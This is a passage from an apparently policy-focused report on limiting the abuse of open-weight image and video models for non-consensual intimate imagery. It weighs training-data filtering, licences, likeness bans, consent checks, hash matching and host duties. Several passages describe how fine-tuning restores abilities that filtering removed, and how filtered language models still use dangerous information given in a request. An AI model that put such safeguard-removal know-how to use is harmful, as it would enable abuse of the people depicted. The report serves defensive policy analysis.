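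The best of more than 20 automatic methods found 94% of the pictures of children, which would still leave millions in a training set of the usual size. Filtered models needed only a few more attempts than unfiltered ones to produce the test image. Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining difficulty, and the researchers showed that it can restore a model's ability to depict a subject even after perfect filtering. They conclude that current filters of this kind give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. Filtering also left some models struggling to draw playgrounds, and some drew older women when asked for a "mother".

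Developers can also try to suppress an ability after training. Most such methods are fragile, but Kamachee and colleagues describe one that resisted limited retraining on sexual images while still letting the model learn harmless ones.

Filtering has worked much better in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of a medium-sized model. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, more than ten times as many as models protected by other methods, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Nude images for retraining an image model are plentiful, but the researchers expect good retraining material on biological weapons to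 be scarce, since the collection and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering still makes the images harder to produce, but one skilled user can share an unlocked version with everyone else, as with the filters on face-swapping programs. Whether filtering deters casual users therefore depends partly on whether hosts agree to store unlocked versions.

### Licence terms

Many developers forbid certain uses in a licence that users accept when they download a model. Gorwa and Veale describe a family of licences called OpenRAIL, which withdraw permission from anyone who uses the model for listed purposes, such as making realistic pictures of people without disclosing that they are synthetic. These licences covered 0.5% of model pages on Hugging Face in September 2022 and almost 10% four months later.

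A licence can influence a company that has a reputation and assets to protect, but it does little to stop someone at home, because the developer will probably never learn what that person made. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten families of open video models and found that five had licences banning non-consensual intimate imagery. The licence for one of the five, Stable Video Diffusion, had two sections on the subject. Even so, on three sexual subreddits the model accounted for 46% of the search hits for the ten families, compared with 24% on three general subreddits. Those hits cover sexual videos of every kind, so they do not show how many users broke the licence, but the ban did not keep the model out of sexual communities.

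A licence also gives a host grounds to remove files, including harmless ones. When Hugging Face took down a model that made Xi Jinping sing, its staff cited a clause in an underlying program's licence that banned "religious and political activities". Gorwa and Veale point out that the model could have produced legitimate satire. Hugging Face lets uploaders choose almost any licence, so if it enforced licences strictly, it would have to apply rules that outsiders wrote.

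### Banning likenesses or banning sexual content

A host can ban models that show real people, or it can allow them and ban only sexual content. The two rules can be compared using a sample of models that Hawkins and colleagues sorted. It contained 2,083 models that showed real people and 619 whose names advertised sexual content. Only 257 were in both groups, mostly because they depicted adult performers.

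A ban on models advertised as sexual would have removed those 257 likeness models and left the other 1,826 online. It would also have removed 362 sexual models that did not depict an identifiable person. Moderators could check sample pictures as well as names, but Civitai already required uploaders to keep those pictures free of sexual content.

A ban on likeness models is easier to apply than a rule about sexual use because it depends on what someone made the model to do, which a title or sample picture often reveals. To apply a rule about sexual use, the host has to predict what people will do on their own computers. Gorwa and Veale note that hosts can judge a model's intended use much more easily than its possible or actual uses.

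A ban on models of real people also blocks parody, political art and ordinary portraits. 404 Media found two models of Vladimir Putin, which people could use to mock him, among those that users had copied from Civitai to Hugging Face. A host could exempt heads of government, but it would then have to decide who else is prominent enough to exempt. Someone could also use an exempted model to make a nude image of the person it depicts.

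Like Civitai's ban, such a rule can miss private people, and it does not cover nudifying adapters, which need a separate rule. Searching by name can find only possible violations. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven words often associated with abusive models and found more than 29,000 results. But the words included "realistic" and "girl", so a moderator would still have to examine each model.

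### Proof of consent and identity checks

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts require evidence of consent before they accept a model of a real person. To be useful, the evidence would have to come from the person depicted, since an uploader can simply claim that she agreed. This requirement would put the burden on the uploader rather than on her.

Consent is harder to define for a downloadable model than for a picture. A woman might agree to a model of her being used for fashion portraits but not for nudes, and the host cannot enforce that limit on someone else's computer. If she later changes her mind, the host can delete only its own copy. Running the model on the host's own image generator, without offering the file for download, would protect her better but would frustrate people who want to work offline.

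A consent rule would also stop most satire, because few politicians would approve satire of themselves. And the host would have to store identity documents or facial scans, which would be a serious liability if someone stole them.

Identity checks on uploaders would make it harder for banned users to return but, as at Pornhub, would not establish that the people depicted consented. Checks also discourage people with good reasons for anonymity, such as artists who make lawful erotic work or satirists living under hostile governments. A host could discourage fewer of them by checking only people who upload models of real people.

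### Gated downloads

Hugging Face lets an uploader require users to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading a model. Gorwa and Veale explain that clicking to accept terms usually binds a user more firmly than a notice on a page. The requirement also creates a record of who downloaded the model, which may deter some casual users.

On Hugging Face, however, the uploader decides whether to use the gate, and someone who publishes an abusive adapter has no reason to use it. People can also give false details, and anyone who gets access can repost the file somewhere without a gate. The system therefore suits a responsible developer better than a host trying to control hostile uploaders. Lawful users also give up some privacy, and developers can turn away researchers they do not want to help.

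A developer can also delay releasing a model for download. Kamachee and colleagues recommend staged release, in which people first use the model through a service the developer controls. The developer can then see how people misuse it and strengthen the safeguards before publishing the weights. Running such a service costs money, so staged release is harder for a university group than for a large company.

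### Matching file hashes

When a host bans a model, it can keep the file's hash and refuse any later upload that matches. Civitai identifies its models with a standard method called SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash. Changing a single letter in a text produces a hash with no visible connection to the original one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

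| What someone uploads | Does it match the banned file's hash? |
|---|---|
| An identical copy | Yes |
| An identical copy with a new file name | Yes |
| The same model after any change to the file's contents | No |
| A new model of the same woman | No |

If Civitai had given Hugging Face the hashes of the models it deleted in 2025, Hugging Face could have blocked identical copies automatically. Checking each file by hand would have been slow because some users were uploading the copies in batches with special software. There is no public sign that the two companies share such a list, though StopNCII already does something similar for pictures.

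A shared list would do almost no harm to lawful users as long as the entries were correct, because two different files practically never have the same SHA-256 hash. But if one host banned a harmless model by mistake, every other host might block it too, so its creator would need a way to appeal.

Hosts should also keep such a list private, because publishing it would help people find the banned models. 404 Media found that people could enter a deleted model's hash on an archive site and get a link to a surviving copy.

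To catch altered files, a host could compare the numbers inside two models or test what images they generate. Both methods would take more computing power and produce more mistakes, and they might still fail to link a newly trained model of the same woman to the old one.

### Acting on frequent uploaders

A small number of accounts supplied most of Civitai's likeness models. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models with the "Celebrity" tag from 2,804 accounts, of which 1,397 had uploaded just one each. Subtracting those leaves 33,042 models from the other 1,407 accounts:

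33,042 ÷ 34,439 = 0.959, or about 96%

Those 1,407 accounts averaged more than 23 models each. The busiest had uploaded 975, or 2.8% of the total.

Even banning the ten busiest accounts would have affected at most 28% of the likeness models, because no account had more than 975. At least 18 accounts, and probably many more, must have supplied half the models. If Civitai had required proof of consent from each uploader's second likeness model onwards, the rule would have covered 31,635 models, or 92%.

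Hosts have good reason to act against frequent uploaders, who have the skill, the picture collections and the habit. Other people could replace them, but probably not immediately. Demand was also concentrated. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* found that a fifth of the people who posted paid requests on Civitai made about half of those requests, and that deepfake requests were more concentrated than other types.

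These figures measure uploads, not harm. A man who uploads only one model may have made it to depict a woman he knows, and a rule aimed at repeat uploaders would miss him. One person can also open several accounts, which is the best argument for combining such a rule with identity checks.

A host that bans an uploader keeps that person's future models off its site, but anyone who downloaded the earlier ones can still upload them elsewhere.

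### Making models harder to find

Search engines and hosts can also stop directing people to the files. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who ran 6,000 Google searches about 100 public figures. Of the searches that combined a name with "deepfake", 99.69% returned a deepfake pornography site on the first page.

Kamachee and colleagues compare this with online piracy. They cite Smith, who concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison supports the idea that inconvenience changes behaviour, but pirates can switch to a legal copy of the same film, while someone looking for a fake nude of a classmate has no legal version to buy and may either search harder or lose interest.

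Demoting search results harms lawful users less than deleting files, because researchers can still use a direct link. But if the search engine blocks whole phrases, it can also hide news coverage and advice for victims. Demotion also doesn't affect people who share links in private groups, as the archivists of Civitai's models did.

### The argument over added risk

Open release allows private use and independent testing. It also lets artists adapt a model to subjects a closed service would refuse, and small companies build products on it without depending on a large competitor. Kamachee and colleagues blame careless releases for much of the abuse, but they do not think open-weight models do more harm than good overall.

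Defenders of open release often ask critics to measure added risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. This is fair, because people made fake nudes with photo editors long before 2022, and Stable Diffusion can't be blamed for every fake made since. If ten similar models are already available, withholding an eleventh may protect hardly anyone.

The same test can also count against a release. Photo editors took skill and time, and earlier AI methods gave unreliable results, so the first version of Stable Diffusion added a good deal of risk. Flux apparently added more, even though Stable Diffusion had been available for two years. In Hawkins and colleagues' Civitai sample, likeness models based on Flux had 721,705 downloads within about five months of its release, compared with 759,049 over a much longer period for those based on Stable Diffusion. The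 sample missed many older models whose names did not mention Stable Diffusion, so the real gap in downloads was wider. But uploads of "Celebrity" models also jumped in the month Flux came out.

Judging each release separately can miss the cumulative harm, because each new model may add little to the ones before it while together they make abuse much easier. Each developer can then cite the previous release as an excuse. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and warn that it encourages a race to the bottom. They reply that many offenders are teenagers with little skill, so even an imperfect obstacle prevents some abuse.

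Creţu and colleagues are much less optimistic about small obstacles, but they are writing about people who seek child sexual abuse material. They assume these offenders are highly motivated, share costs and will wait days for a result. Both views can be right, because an obstacle that would not stop a determined offender could still make a schoolboy give up after ten minutes and so spare a classmate.

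The case for placing duties on hosts is stronger than for restricting base models. Withholding a base model hurts all of its users, because it has many lawful uses. A model made to reproduce one woman's likeness has far fewer, and it adds an obvious risk to her in particular. If a host removes it, artists and researchers can still use the base model.

The main danger is that hosts will remove too much to protect themselves. In 2020, GitHub took down a popular program for downloading online videos after the music industry complained. According to Gorwa and Veale, it restored the program after a public outcry and, apparently, legal advice, then set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar claims. A small host could not afford such a fund, so any duty placed on hosts should come with clear limits and a workable way to appeal.

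### Video, voice and language models

Open video models are closely repeating the history of image models, as people share them on the same hosts and adapt them in the same way. Kamachee and colleagues found that Wan, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 62% of the search hits for sexual video models on Civitai and an archive of it. Alibaba had reported filtering its training data for sexual content, but gave it one sentence and no details. None of the ten developers in the study reported testing what their model could do after retraining.

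A likeness ban may be less useful for video because many video models can animate a single photograph of a woman without needing a separate model of her. Rules against adapters made for sexual video would matter more.

Voice models are closer to likeness models, since people often train them to imitate a particular person. A host can ask for that person's consent or share the hashes of banned files. But much of the harm from a cloned voice comes from deception, which a clear label can reduce, while labeling a fake nude does little for the woman in it.

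The comparison is weakest for the dangers that worry developers of large language models, such as help with biological weapons. Synthetic intimate imagery always has an identifiable victim, who can refuse consent, recognise herself and demand removal. Moderators can also often tell from her name or face what a file is for. Nobody can give or refuse consent on behalf of everyone a weapon might kill, and moderators may not be able to tell from a model's title that it contains dangerous knowledge.

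Partial success is also worth more against fake nudes than against biological weapons. If a host deters nine out of ten people who want to make fake nudes, many women are better off, but a single undeterred person who wants to build a biological weapon could still cause a catastrophe. Filtering the training data is more promising for biological weapons, because O'Brien and colleagues found that it could withstand a good deal of retraining. However, their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a request, and none of the defences they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied information.
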